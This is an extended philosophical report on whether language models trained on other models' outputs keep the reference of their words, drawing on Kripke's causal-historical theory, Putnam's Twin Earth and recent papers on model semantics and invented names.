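# Does training on other models' outputs weaken what a model's representations are about?

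## What it is for a model's representation to be about something

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to follow the words so far. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) describes it as a system that captures the statistical distribution of word sequences in a collection of texts. Until recently, people wrote nearly all of those texts, but a growing share now comes from other language models. A model may therefore learn the name "Peano" from a passage that another model wrote, and that model may have learned it from a third. Is the name then still about Giuseppe Peano, the Italian mathematician? If it is, can we still rely on the model for facts about him? These questions are easy to confuse, but they may have different answers.

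Training usually goes in stages. During pretraining, developers give the model a very large body of text and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) so that it assigns more probability to the word that comes next. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour the developers want, such as helpful answers to questions. In a further stage, people or other models rate the model's answers, and the developers adjust the weights to make the kinds of answer that get good ratings more likely.

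Text from models can come in at any of these stages. Synthetic data is training data that a model produced. In distillation, a "student" model learns to reproduce a "teacher" model's outputs or its output probabilities, which carry more detail because they include the words the teacher nearly chose. In recursive training, each model in a series learns partly or wholly from the outputs of earlier ones, either because its developers arranged it or because they collected web pages that earlier models had written. In this report, such a series is a lineage and each model in it is a generation. Fresh data comes from people or instruments in contact with the world. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) puts model collapse, a loss of quality and variety that recursive training can cause, first in its list of risks.

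A word that a model prints can stand for something, and perhaps an internal state of the model can too. An internal state here is a pattern in the numbers the model computes while it processes text, and "representation" covers both words and internal states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) defines reference as a relation between representational tokens, such as a particular use of a name, and objects or properties. It says that concepts, mental maps and pictures can also refer. Most of the philosophy is about words, though, and proper names are the easiest place to start.

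### The description theory and Luke's mistake

Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell held versions of the view that a name refers by way of a description in the speaker's mind. On this view, a speaker who uses "Peano" has in mind a description like "the man who discovered such and such axioms", and the name refers to the one person who fits it. Ordinary conversation gives the view some support. If two friends know two men named Boris and one says that Boris likes to party, the other may ask which Boris, and a description such as "the former Prime Minister" answers the question.

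Later versions replaced the single description with a cluster of descriptions. Saul Kripke sets out this cluster theory in his 1970 lectures, *Naming and Necessity*. The theory gives a weight to each property that the speaker believes X to have, and "X" refers to the one thing that has most of those properties, by weight. If no single thing does, the name does not refer.

If a name refers to whoever fits the descriptions associated with it, bad information would be enough to break reference. When models learn from other models' outputs, copying introduces errors into those descriptions. With enough errors, the descriptions would fit somebody else or nobody, and the name would then refer to somebody else or nobody too.

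Mandelkern and Linzen describe a case that counts against the description theory. Luke, who is taking a logic class, first hears of Peano in a one-sentence article, which says that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. The article is wrong, because the proof was Kurt Gödel's. Luke then texts a friend that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. He has said something false about Peano, which he could do only if his word "Peano" referred to Peano. The description theory implies instead that he said something true about Gödel, because Gödel is the man who fits the only substantial description Luke has, and that is very hard to believe.

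A thinner description, such as "the man whose contemporaries knew him as Peano", doesn't determine whom Luke is talking about either. If both logicians had gone by "Georg Kreisel" in their lifetimes and later writers had given them the names we use, that description would fit neither man, but Luke would still be talking about Peano.

The story reworks cases of Kripke's. In the best known, which is invented, Gödel stole his theorem from an obscure man named Schmidt. People who know Gödel only as the theorem's discoverer still refer to Gödel, not Schmidt, when they use his name. Kripke also gave a real example. Many people think of Peano as the discoverer of the axioms for the natural numbers, but Kripke had heard that Richard Dedekind discovered them. People who say "Peano" are still referring to Peano, not Dedekind. Other speakers have too little information rather than wrong information.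 Someone who can say of Richard Feynman only that he is "a physicist or something" can't describe him in a way that distinguishes him from other physicists, but still refers to him.

Defenders of descriptions have two serious replies. The first makes the description social, so that "Gödel" means "the man to whom people commonly attribute the theorem". Kripke objects that this is circular. People can attribute a theorem to Gödel only if they can already refer to him, so a whole community cannot fix the name's reference this way. The second reply, from Peter Strawson, lets one speaker's reference depend on another's, through a description like "the man Jones calls Cicero". But a speaker may be wrong about where he got the name. Suppose he learned "Cicero" from people who used it for the Roman orator, but later comes to believe he got it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy. Strawson's description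 now picks out the spy, but the speaker is surely still talking about the orator. Reference therefore depends on the route the name actually took, whatever the speaker believes about it. This helps anyone who wants to extend the account to language models, which generally keep no record of which document they learned a name from.

Still, words do not refer automatically. Suppose ants at a picnic leave a trail in the sand that happens to form the same sentence Luke sent. The ants have said nothing about Peano, true or false, even though the shapes are the same. Luke's knowledge of Peano can't explain the difference, because he knows almost nothing about him. Mandelkern and Linzen's explanation is that Luke got the word from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano, while the ants' pattern has no such history.

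### Water, elms and experts

Hilary Putnam, in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), similarly argued that what is in a speaker's head does not settle what a word for a kind of stuff applies to. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is not H₂O but a compound with a long chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ. At normal temperatures and pressures nobody could tell XYZ from water, and people there call it "water". In 1750, before chemists on either planet could have found the difference, a speaker on Earth and his duplicate on Twin Earth could match in every thought, feeling and bit of inner monologue. Yet the speaker on Earth would use "water" for H₂O, and his duplicate would use it for XYZ.

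Putnam argues that a person who points at a glass and says "this is water" is applying the word to whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass and as most of what others have been calling water. It may take any amount of research to find out what is the same liquid. An English speaker of 1750 who met XYZ would therefore have called it water and been wrong. This is Putnam's answer to the objection that the word covered both liquids in 1750 and that chemistry later narrowed it.

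Putnam's other example is an everyday one. He could not tell an elm from a beech, and admitted that his concepts of the two were exactly the same. Still, his word "elm" referred to elms. If he had pointed at an elm and said "that's a beech", he would have said something false. This is possible because other people can tell the two trees apart. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labor, and compared such words to a steamship, which takes a crew, rather than a hammer, which one person can use. "Gold" is another such word. Many people wear gold rings and care that the rings are gold, but only a few know how to test the metal.

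There is a limit in this that will matter for models. Putnam thought that we could hardly use words like "elm" if no one at all had a way of recognising elms. An individual speaker can do without the ability because somebody else has it. (In 1750 there were no experts on water of the relevant kind. He suggested in passing that one could treat that case as a division of labor across time.)

### Fixing a referent and passing it on

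If descriptions do not usually connect a name to its bearer, something else must. Kripke's account, known as the causal-historical theory, has two parts.

First, somebody fixes a name's referent in what he calls an initial baptism. The namer is usually in the presence of the thing, as parents are with a baby, but can also pick it out by description. If the astronomer Leverrier named Neptune before anyone had seen it, he did so by describing it as the planet responsible for certain irregularities in the orbits of other planets. That description fixes the referent but does not become the meaning of the name. If something had knocked Neptune off course a million years earlier, it would not have caused those irregularities, but it would still have been Neptune. A baptism is one kind of grounding event, which ties a word directly to its referent. Devitt (1998) emphasises in *Historical–causal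 theories* that a name can have many more grounding events after its baptism.

The parents then use the name with their friends, who use it with others, and it passes along a chain of speakers to people who have never met the bearer and could not pick him out. Each of these people borrows the reference from someone earlier in the chain, and can do so without remembering who that was.

Kripke thinks that a person who borrows a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person he heard it from. Suppose he hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark. A causal chain runs from the French emperor to this new use of the name, and on to everyone who hears about the aardvark from him, but they all use the name to refer to the aardvark. A causal connection alone is therefore not enough to preserve reference. It is disputed whether a language model can have even a minimal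 intention of the required sort.

Kripke offered his causal picture of reference as better than the description theory's, but not as a full theory with necessary and sufficient conditions. Children's use of "Santa Claus" has a causal history that may lead back to a certain saint, yet they probably do not refer to him. Kripke also considered a teacher who tells the class that "George Smith" squared the circle, using the first name that comes to mind, which happens to be the name of the man next door. He was not sure whether the pupils then have a false belief about the neighbour. Gareth Evans later objected with cases in which a name changes its bearer although nobody meant to change it. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), a recent paper on language models, describes the appeal to history as powerful but raises the concern that history alone makes reference look too thin. The positive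 account is therefore less secure than the case against descriptions, which is strong enough to support the conclusion that, for models too, false information about a thing does not by itself stop a word from referring to it.

### Words, speakers and internal states

So far, "Luke refers to Peano" and "Luke's word refers to Peano" have been true or false together, but a speaker and the word he uses can refer to different people. In Kripke's example, two people see Smith raking leaves in the distance and mistake him for Jones. One asks, "What is Jones doing?" and the other answers, "Raking the leaves." The name "Jones" never names Smith in their language, yet in some sense they were talking about Smith. Kripke calls Jones the semantic referent and Smith the speaker's referent.

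In *Speaker's reference, semantic reference, and the Gricean project*, Bianchi (2019) says that speaker's reference requires a speaker to wish to talk about a particular object, believe that the name refers to that object, and use the name to assert or ask something. These are demanding psychological conditions for a language model to meet. The reference of the word itself may require much less. For Kripke, someone who borrows a name must intend to keep its reference, whereas Bianchi holds that the speaker's mind plays no part in determining what a proper name refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen make their case only for words and leave open whether the model itself refers. This restriction is sensible, because a model's false sentence about Peano can mislead a reader about him whether or not the model wished to talk about anything.

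When a model processes a sentence about Peano, some pattern in its internal activity may play the part that a thought of Peano would play in a person. Nobody assigned that pattern to Peano in the way that someone gave him his name. The pattern also doesn't pass to a second model that learns from the first one's text, because the second model receives words and has to form its own states. David Kaplan's idea, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests one way to connect words and internal states: hearing a name leaves a trace in the mind, a mental counterpart of the name, that refers directly to the name's bearer. If models form something similar, their states might inherit reference through words. If they don't, what an internal state is about must depend on something other than the history of a name, such as what the state responds to or what the model uses it for.

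### Reference, tracking and accuracy

When people ask whether a model has lost touch with the world, they may be asking about reference, tracking or accuracy. Reference is the relation between a representation and the thing it is about. Tracking is how reliably the representation varies with that thing. Accuracy is the share of the model's statements about its referents that are true now.

Suppose developers retrain a small model every month on data that includes the local highway office's notices, and people ask it whether the Penny Bridge is open. Normally, the name "Penny Bridge" refers to the bridge, the model's answer changes when the bridge opens or closes, and the answer is true.

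Now the notices stop, and each month's model learns about the bridge only from the previous month's answers. The last notice listed the bridge as open, and it happens to stay open. "Penny Bridge" still refers to the bridge, and the answer is still true. But the model no longer tracks whether the bridge is open, because it would have given the same answer if the bridge had closed.

Suppose instead that the notices keep coming, but a software fault at the office swaps "open" and "closed". The model's answer then changes whenever the bridge opens or closes, but it is always wrong. Anyone who knew about the fault could still use the model to find out whether to take the bridge, which is a fair sign that its answers track the bridge's state even though they are inaccurate.

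Reference is harder to isolate, because tracking and accuracy are both defined in terms of what the representation is about, and without a referent there is nothing to track or be right about. The closest case is one where the referent changes but the answers stay the same. Suppose the clerk who prepares the data decides to use "Penny Bridge" as the name of a new footbridge next to the old bridge, much as someone in Kripke's example names a pet aardvark "Napoleon", and the model learns the name only from this clerk. High water always closes both bridges on the same days. On Kripke's picture, the model's answers are now about the footbridge, but they still match the state of the old bridge, so counting right and wrong answers would not reveal the change.

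Whether training on other models' outputs makes a model's representations less accurate depends on the subject and on how careful the copying is. The facts of Peano's life won't change, so a lineage of models can lose them only by garbling or dropping them. But a bridge can close, and then even perfect copying passes on an answer that was true for an earlier generation and is now false. Accuracy may also improve if someone checks the synthetic data and removes false sentences before training. Only experiments can show how much accuracy is lost or gained in practice.

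Part of the answer about tracking needs no experiment. If a lineage of models receives no fresh data after some date, and the bridge closes a week later, the later models learn from the same texts as they would have if the bridge had stayed open. The closure therefore cannot affect the models, however large or well built they are. At best they could predict it from what the lineage had already learned. Later models may preserve the differences that the earlier data did record, or they may blur them, so that the fifth generation can no longer tell apart two kinds of tree that the first could.

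Reference is different again, because it does not weaken as the chain of borrowing gets longer. "Peano" had passed through many speakers before it reached Luke, most of whom knew little about the man, and the number of them made no difference to whom Luke was talking about. On the simple form of the causal-historical theory, each link either keeps the reference or fails to keep it, so adding a generation of models does not by itself weaken the reference. Losing it would take a break in the chain, like the one in the aardvark case or of some other kind. But this assumes that the first model in the lineage had borrowed the reference from human writers.

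## Whether a model inherits reference from human text

A model that learns only from text has no contact with Peano, coconuts, or anything else its words are supposed to be about. Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning, however well it predicts text. If they are right, and the same is true of reference, then later models in a lineage have no reference to lose.

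### The octopus and the dictionary

Bender and Koller use "form" to mean any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page, bytes, or movements of the mouth or hands. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, written M ⊆ E × I. This is a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that people can use e to evoke. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. An expression also has a conventional meaning, which stays the same across its uses and also connects it to the world. A model in training receives expressions but never the intents paired with them, so it has nothing from which to learn the pairing.

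In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place. It handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult. The octopus has no idea what "coconut" or "rope" stands for, so it sends back something B used to say in reply to similar messages, "Cool idea, great job!" Later a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus cannot help. If A found the earlier replies meaningful, that was because A did all the interpreting.

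Bender and Koller connect this with an example from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. A person who speaks no Chinese could not learn what Chinese words mean from a Chinese dictionary alone, because every definition leads only to more Chinese words. Someone who already knew another language might decipher a little of the dictionary, as scholars have done with dead languages, but a model starts with no language at all.

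The prediction about the bear now looks wrong. When Bender and Koller gave a similar plea for help to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Models in 2026 handle such requests easily. A sceptic can fairly reply that good advice might come from patterns in what people have written about bears. But if so, the quality of the answers was never a test of reference, and the bad answers weren't evidence against reference either.

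The octopus argument also has a gap, at least as an argument about reference. It concerns whether a system can learn how words relate to things, which Mandelkern and Linzen point out is a different question from whether the system's words refer to those things. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" still referred to elms. The octopus's inability to pick out a coconut from a row of objects therefore does not by itself show that its word "coconut" fails to refer.

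### Strings with histories

Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the sceptic misdescribes the input. Training data consists of strings that people wrote while using words to refer, not bare shapes, and those strings have histories that lead back to the things the words refer to. A model has no access to these histories, but neither does Luke, and his word "Peano" still refers. If a model learns from the sentence that Luke read and then prints that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, its ignorance of Peano can't be what makes it different from Luke. Whether its word refers to Peano depends on whether the model belongs, as Luke does and the ants do not, to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

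Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have settled whether models belong to the linguistic community. Their evidence that models do belong is that they use language and respond to it in ordinary ways. This is fairly weak evidence, since the octopus did the same until the catapult came up. They do more to weaken the case against membership. One possible requirement is the ability to draw the usual inferences, for instance from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree", but these connect words with other words, which is what models do best. Another possible requirement is having certain intentions. Luke's case already rules out requiring an intention to refer to whoever fits one's beliefs. A more plausible requirement is an intention that the word refer to whatever its history in the community makes it refer to. Few speakers ever think this explicitly, so the intention would have to be implicit,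 like the one we ascribe to a small child who uses names successfully. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have even an implicit intention of this kind.

They end with a thought experiment about Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows him text and sends out messages in response to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it competently. When Izzy writes "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", most people would say that he has referred to Peano. The case is good evidence that reference does not require sensory contact with the world. It does not help with the question about intentions, because Izzy is human and presumably has intentions.

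### Borrowing a name without intending to

In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), Koch takes up the question that Mandelkern and Linzen leave open. He grants that models have no mental states, and so no intentions, and asks what purpose the intention serves in Kripke's account.

He answers by separating learning a name from using it afterwards. People mostly use names automatically. Someone who mentions Obama over dinner does not also form an intention to use "Obama" the way she once heard others use it. A later use keeps its reference as long as the speaker has not decided to use the name for something else, and a model that cannot form intentions meets this condition trivially.

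Learning a name asks for more. A person doesn't join a chain of users merely by starting to make the same sound, and Koch accepts that something must secure continuity between the earlier uses and the new ones. In people, this is plausibly an intention to use the name as others do, whoever its bearer may be. (He rejects the stronger demand that the learner intend to refer to one particular person, because that would require knowledge of the kind that Kripke showed borrowers can lack.)

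Koch argues that in a language model, training takes the place of Kripke's requirement that speakers intend to use a name for the same thing as the people they learned it from. The requirement excludes cases like the man who names his aardvark "Napoleon". On Koch's view, such cases don't arise in language models because developers build them to pick up words and apply them as the training texts do. He admits that this depends on how developers happen to train models, since they could also train one to depart from human usage. He limits the conclusion to what the words refer to, and extends it from proper names to a wider class he calls paradigm terms.

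An intention is one way to secure continuity, and there may be others, but it is less clear that predicting the next word is one of them. Pretraining rewards a model for putting "Peano" where human writers would put it. That makes the model's *distribution* of the word match theirs, but Koch needs the *reference* to match. Two groups can use a word in the same way and refer to different things, as with "water" on Earth and Twin Earth. Koch could answer that the model got its distribution from our texts and not from Twin Earth's. That seems right, but it means that the reference depends on the causal route from the texts to the model rather than on the match in usage. So we need to know which causal routes are good enough to preserve reference.

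### From the photocopier to the language model

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, begin with a case of inherited reference that few would dispute. A page falls out of a biography of Shakespeare and into a malfunctioning photocopier, which copies it. The word "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, although nobody intended to make the copy. Lederman and Mahowald call the biographer's reference basic, and stipulate that only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce basic reference. The copy's reference is derivative, meaning that it depends on a causal chain back to an original.

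Lederman and Mahowald next consider a unigram model, a very crude language model that picks single written words at random from its data and copies them out. Each word inherits its reference from the data, just as it would on a photocopy. The strings are nearly always gibberish. Very rarely, the program will print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", but the words are in that order by chance, and Lederman and Mahowald judge that the result is no more a sentence than a pattern the wind has blown into a sand dune.

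A slightly better program replaces the names in a human-written sentence with other names from its data. Given the sentence about Shakespeare, it might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". That sentence is false, and possibly no one has ever thought it, but it is meaningful. The name and the rest of the sentence came from different places in the data, and both originally came from human writing.

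This suggests a general requirement, which they call causal sensitivity. For new sentences to be derivatively meaningful, the process that produces them must respond to the right high-level features of the data and pass those features on. Their test asks two questions about a property P:

1. If the data had P, would the model reliably produce text that has P?
2. If the data lacked P, would the model reliably produce text that lacks P?

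They offer this only as a rough guide, neither necessary nor sufficient. They propose testing whether text is intelligible rather than grammatical, since a string such as "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but means nothing. Modern models seem to pass, since nearly all the text these models produce is intelligible, and a model that had learned from gibberish would presumably produce gibberish. The test doesn't require truth, so a model that gives Shakespeare's year of birth as 2023 can still pass. This is useful because it separates reference from accuracy.

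The step from the unigram model to a modern one is the weakest part of the argument. Lederman and Mahowald imagine the unigram model picking a particular written word and copying it. A modern model computes each next word from its weights, which a huge number of sentences have each adjusted slightly. When it prints "Shakespeare", there is usually no single inscription in the data that it is copying. They reply that low-level mechanisms don't matter. A photocopier responds to ink, but it prints words when, and only when, someone puts words into it, and this is enough for the copies to be meaningful. If they are right, a model can pass on reference through statistics.

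### Statistics, designers and missing intentions

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, an essay written in reply to Koch, denies that ChatGPT has a place in the chains of communication through which people borrow names. It argues that training treats people's posts as data about sequences of words, not as sentences with referents. Similarly, someone who wanted to know how often "and" occurs in philosophy books could count its occurrences in Kant, and the count would be the same whether or not Kant meant anything by his sentences.

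The essay treats ChatGPT's sentences as meaningful. In its example, a father and son who are both called Samuel share an e-mail account. When their bank's computer sends a message to "Samuel", the name refers to only one of them because of the shared purposes of the bank and its customers, even though nobody at the bank has either man in mind. Likewise, a thermostat's display of "The temperature is 70.3 F" is true because people designed the thermostat to show the correct temperature and it works. ChatGPT's designers meant it to give true answers to questions, and to a large extent they succeeded. Human writing still matters in this account, because if an exact duplicate of ChatGPT came into existence by accident, without being shaped by anyone's writing, its sentences would not be true or false.

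According to the essay, ChatGPT treats names more or less as descriptions, so the description theory, which fails for people, is nearly right for the model. If this is correct, errors in what a model has learned about Peano could change whom its word "Peano" refers to, and Luke's case would offer no reassurance, because Luke is a person.

The evidence for all this is not strong. The essay relies partly on ChatGPT's own account of how it works, on the grounds that such answers reproduce public documentation. But one of the answers it reprints includes the claim that training preserves the same causal continuity that secures reference for human speakers, which is closer to Koch's view. The analogy with counting is also poor, because what a model prints about Peano depends heavily on what people wrote about him, while the number of times Kant used "and" doesn't depend on his subject.

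Appealing to design intentions has its own difficulty, which Lederman and Mahowald raise when discussing names that models invent. Suppose two teams build effectively the same model, one to measure the probability of sentences and the other to serve as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the chatbot's text were meaningful. Someone who thinks purpose is what distinguishes a thermostat's display from a stain shaped like "70.3" may accept this result, but the chain view does not imply it.

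A different objection applies however a model is trained. In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory argues that on widely held views about what gives words meaning, chatbots' outputs should have none, because chatbots have no communicative intentions and do not follow linguistic conventions. According to Koch, Mallory regards treating the outputs as meaningful as a useful fiction, and allows that a causal chain may connect them to the training data, but objects that the machine does not secure this chain by intentionally repeating anything. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* reaches a similar conclusion and adds that deference to other speakers cannot make up for the missing intentions, although people can still gain knowledge from the outputs.

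The accidental photocopy shows that the last link in a chain needs no intention. Mallory's side can reply that somebody wrote the sentence on the photocopied page and meant it, while nobody ever meant the new sentence that a model prints. So the dispute is about whether a new sentence needs a producer who means something by it. Pepp, in *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, thinks that meaning has two sources: the beliefs and intentions of the person who produces the words, and the language the words belong to. On this view, human speech draws on both, and a model's text only on the language. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, similarly recommends judging models by theories of how language gets its content rather than how minds do. On his view, an existing language can give meaning to text from a system that has no mental states. But he thinks that on one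 such theory a model can use names but cannot be a "producer", one of the people who keep a naming practice going.

Pepp and Grindrod make the stronger case about the reference of words. A model's lack of intentions is a serious reason to doubt that the model itself refers to anybody, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the name in its sentence does.

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* accepts the chain from a printed word to an object but argues that it explains too little, because it leaves out how people use the word. People who use "Paris" can tell the city in France from the one in Texas, accept correction, answer further questions and recognise when the topic comes up again. The paper calls this pattern of descriptions, inferences and social practice a referential profile, and claims that training turns the traces of such profiles in human text into stable numerical relations inside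 the model.

Much of what a profile does seems to belong to competence with a name, and people can refer without much competence. Luke, for example, would do badly on most of that list. But the objection exposes a gap. Many names have several bearers, and the training data contains chains that lead to every one of them, so the existence of these chains can't settle which one a model's use of "Paris" belongs to. The context can settle it if the model has learned enough about how people use the name to respond to the context correctly. So reference probably depends on something inside the model as well as on causal history, at least where names are ambiguous.

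### Five positions and a sixth

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts most of these views with a distinction between inferential semantics, which concerns how expressions relate to each other, and referential semantics, which concerns how they relate to the world. He finds five positions in the literature:

- Models have syntax and no semantics. Søgaard puts Bender and Koller here, together with the philosopher John Searle.
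- Models have inferential semantics only. They capture the fact that buying a car is buying a vehicle, but their words don't reach the car. Søgaard suspects that the first group would accept this if pressed.
- Models also have referential semantics, because their internal states form a structure similar enough to the things represented that one can map one onto the other.
- Models have referential semantics because they take part in communicative chains. Mandelkern and Linzen, Lederman and Mahowald, and Koch are here.
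- Only chatbots have referential semantics, which they get from human feedback.

Søgaard's own position is a sixth, on which internal structure and external causes both contribute to reference. Colour words may depend more on internal structure, and proper names more on causal chains. The design-intention view fits with the external causes, since Søgaard counts developers among them. Mallory's view is harder to place because the scheme does not cover intentions.

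Søgaard's main complaint about chain views is that they are too permissive. A model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would have just as much causal contact with its training text as any other model. Similarly, two models might both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because of the word "slams" and the other because of the word "Benny". The first has learned something better, but the chain view gives no reason to say so. This is a good objection to a theory of understanding, which is what Søgaard wants, but a weaker one to a theory of reference, because people can refer to the same man without understanding him equally well, as Luke and a historian of logic do.

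Søgaard also argues against the view that only chatbots refer. If a pretrained model already handled dialogue so well that fine-tuning changed none of its weights, the models before and after fine-tuning would be identical, yet only the fine-tuned one's words would refer. Søgaard finds this absurd. But Putnam's speaker on Earth and his duplicate on Twin Earth are also internally identical and refer to different things, so anyone who accepts that case can't reject this one merely because the two models are identical. A better reason to doubt that only chatbots refer is that models without human feedback already produce what looks like meaningful text, as Lederman and Mahowald observe.

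### What a second link would need

Nearly all of this reasoning starts from text that people wrote. Lederman and Mahowald state this assumption and set aside the fact that large text collections probably contain some machine-generated text. Suppose a second model learns the name "Peano" from sentences the first model printed.

Mandelkern and Linzen's argument extends to a second model trained on a first model's output only if the first model's sentences count as uses of the name within the community. The second model would then also learn from strings with the right kind of history. Koch's argument extends only if the names in the first model's text already refer, and if training on that text secures continuity as well as training on human text did. He describes the training texts as the work of people who are themselves links in the chain, so his description would have to be broadened to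 include text with no human author. Lederman and Mahowald's account requires a causal route from the second model through the first to human inscriptions, much as a copy of a copy leads back to the original page. It also requires the second model to be sensitive to the intelligibility of the first model's text.

If reference comes from design, the second model's developers must have built it to give true answers and succeeded, and its data must still derive, at least indirectly, from human writing. If reference comes from human feedback, the second model needs feedback of its own. For those who side with Mallory, the first model has no reference to pass on because it lacks the necessary intentions, so a person would have to supply them, perhaps by reading the first model's sentences and adopting them as her own. The profile account requires the first model's text to preserve enough of the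 pattern of use around "Peano" for training to rebuild it. If reference comes from internal structure, the second model's states must still match the things they represent, which depends on how much of that structure the first model's text preserves.

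## What happens to reference when models learn from models

Suppose that a model's word "Peano" refers to Peano because the model learned it from people whose use of the name goes back to him. A second model learns the name from the first model's text, a third from the second's, and so on for fifty generations. On Kripke's picture, the length of this chain doesn't threaten reference. Sainsbury (2025), in *“Adequate Ideas” and Proper Names*, defends a version of that picture on which someone who picks up a name denotes whoever his sources denoted, or nobody if they denoted nobody. This rule depends only on the previous link, so the fiftieth borrower is in the same position as the second.

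Changes in the word don't matter much either. Michaelson (2022), in *The Vagaries of Reference*, imagines that his parents' dog Randy becomes famous online as "Candy", a typo for his real name. People who know the dog only as Candy would still refer to him, as long as an unbroken chain leads back to the day the parents named him.

Derivative reference, the kind a photocopy has, can survive many rounds of copying. Lederman and Mahowald point out that the word "Shakespeare" on the 131st page of the 1004th copy of the third printing of a biography refers to the poet. But their argument about language models assumes that people wrote the training text, so it needs checking for models trained on other models' outputs. They require that each word in a new sentence trace back to an original inscription, which it can do through several models as well as through one. They also require that the process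 that puts the words together be sensitive to whether its data is intelligible, and a chain of models could be less sensitive than a single model. Models often write tidier prose than the web pages they learned from. If each generation tidies up a little, the fifth generation's text might read equally well whether the original human text was clean or somewhat garbled. Still, a chain that started from pure gibberish would have nothing to tidy and would presumably keep producing gibberish. That seems to be enough sensitivity for the argument to extend to later generations, at least for names that came from people's writing.

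A longer chain has more chances to break. If each generation had a one percent chance of breaking the chain for a given name (an invented figure), the probability that the chain would remain unbroken after fifty generations would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent. But if the chain remained unbroken, the name would still refer as fully as it did at the start.

It is harder to say what breaks a chain. According to Noonan's *The Problem of Reference Change*, Michael Dummett complained that Kripke's account has no room for an honest misunderstanding. If each speaker need only *intend* to keep the reference, the intention may fail. Requiring each speaker to *succeed* guarantees that the reference survives, but then the account no longer explains anything. So we need an independent idea of how a link fails.

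### Names that a model invents

Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT (GPT-4) to choose a real historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person, and state true facts using that name. It described "Marion Starlight", born in the eighteenth century, who wrote a famous pamphlet for the rights of the third estate, took part in the Committee of Public Safety, became paranoid, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald take this to be Robespierre. Presumably nobody had ever called him Marion Starlight, so the name could not have inherited its reference from the training data. They call this the novel reference problem. In a purer version, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and then describes them. Nobody could have referred to those parts before, because they did not exist.

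Could some human being have supplied the reference? Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- People who rate a model's answers during training. But a model without that training could probably play the same game.
- The designers, who might intend in advance that the model's words should refer, much as the maker of a thermometer intends any number it shows to stand for a temperature. The objection is the one about two teams that build the same model for different purposes.
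- The person who wrote the prompt, who might intend the name to refer to whoever best fits the answer. But a program that strings words together at random could, by a fluke, have produced the same prompt.
- The reader. They find this the most promising option, but a reader can also make perfect sense of a sentence that the wind has blown into the sand.

Lederman and Mahowald then consider whether the model itself might intend the name to refer to Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions just when supposing that it is rational and has them explains its behaviour well. The hypothesis that the model means Robespierre explains its answer and predicts how it would answer further questions about Marion Starlight. They conclude that anyone with some confidence in interpretationism should count this as evidence that models have intentions.

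A less dramatic explanation may be that the model introduced the name by description. Koch observes that a model can't name a thing by pointing at it, but could in principle do so by describing it, as Leverrier did with "Neptune". The words around "Marion Starlight" already refer to the French monarchy and the Committee of Public Safety, and together they might pick out a man, though not very well. The famous pamphlet for the third estate was by the Abbé Sieyès, who survived the Revolution by decades. Much of the rest fits Saint-Just, who was guillotined on the same day as Robespierre. If the model did not settle on Robespierre before it began writing, we can say only that he fits most of the description. False information can damage reference here, because errors in the description that introduces a name can leave it with the wrong bearer or none, whereas errors about Peano don't change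 whom "Peano" refers to.

If we don't assume that people wrote the training text, it can include names that models made up. A second model may learn the name "Marion Starlight" from a web page that a first model wrote. If the first model fixed a referent for the name, the second can borrow it in the usual way. If a human reader has to supply the reference, the name may not refer to anything, since one program can publish the page and another can collect it without anyone reading it.

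Many invented names probably stand for nothing. A model asked for sources may make up a paper and an author, "H. Lindqvist", to go with it. Leverrier likewise explained irregularities in Mercury's orbit, after his success with Neptune, by another unseen planet, Vulcan, which turned out not to exist. On Sainsbury's rule, people who borrow an empty name get an empty name. So fifty generations of models could build up a detailed and consistent biography of H. Lindqvist without giving the name a bearer. Even if a real person happened to match the biography, the name would not refer to her unless somebody began using it for her. Agreement between generations is therefore no evidence that a name stands for anyone.

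### How "Madagascar" came to name an island

A name can also come to refer to something else without anyone intending it. Gareth Evans's 1973 example is "Madagascar". In Michaelson's simplified version, the name at first referred only to part of the African mainland. Marco Polo heard it from sailors and meant to use it as they did, but he came to believe the place was an island, and his *Travels* spread this belief. Mapmakers drew a large island off the east coast of Africa and labelled it "Madagascar". Around 1500 a storm drove the Portuguese captain Diogo Dias to a large island roughly where his map showed one, and he called it by the name on the map. (The real Dias first called it Saint Lawrence, and *Madagascar revisited* (Burgess, 2014) places the decisive shift in the sixteenth century.) The name now refers to the island, although every speaker in the story intended to keep the old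 reference.

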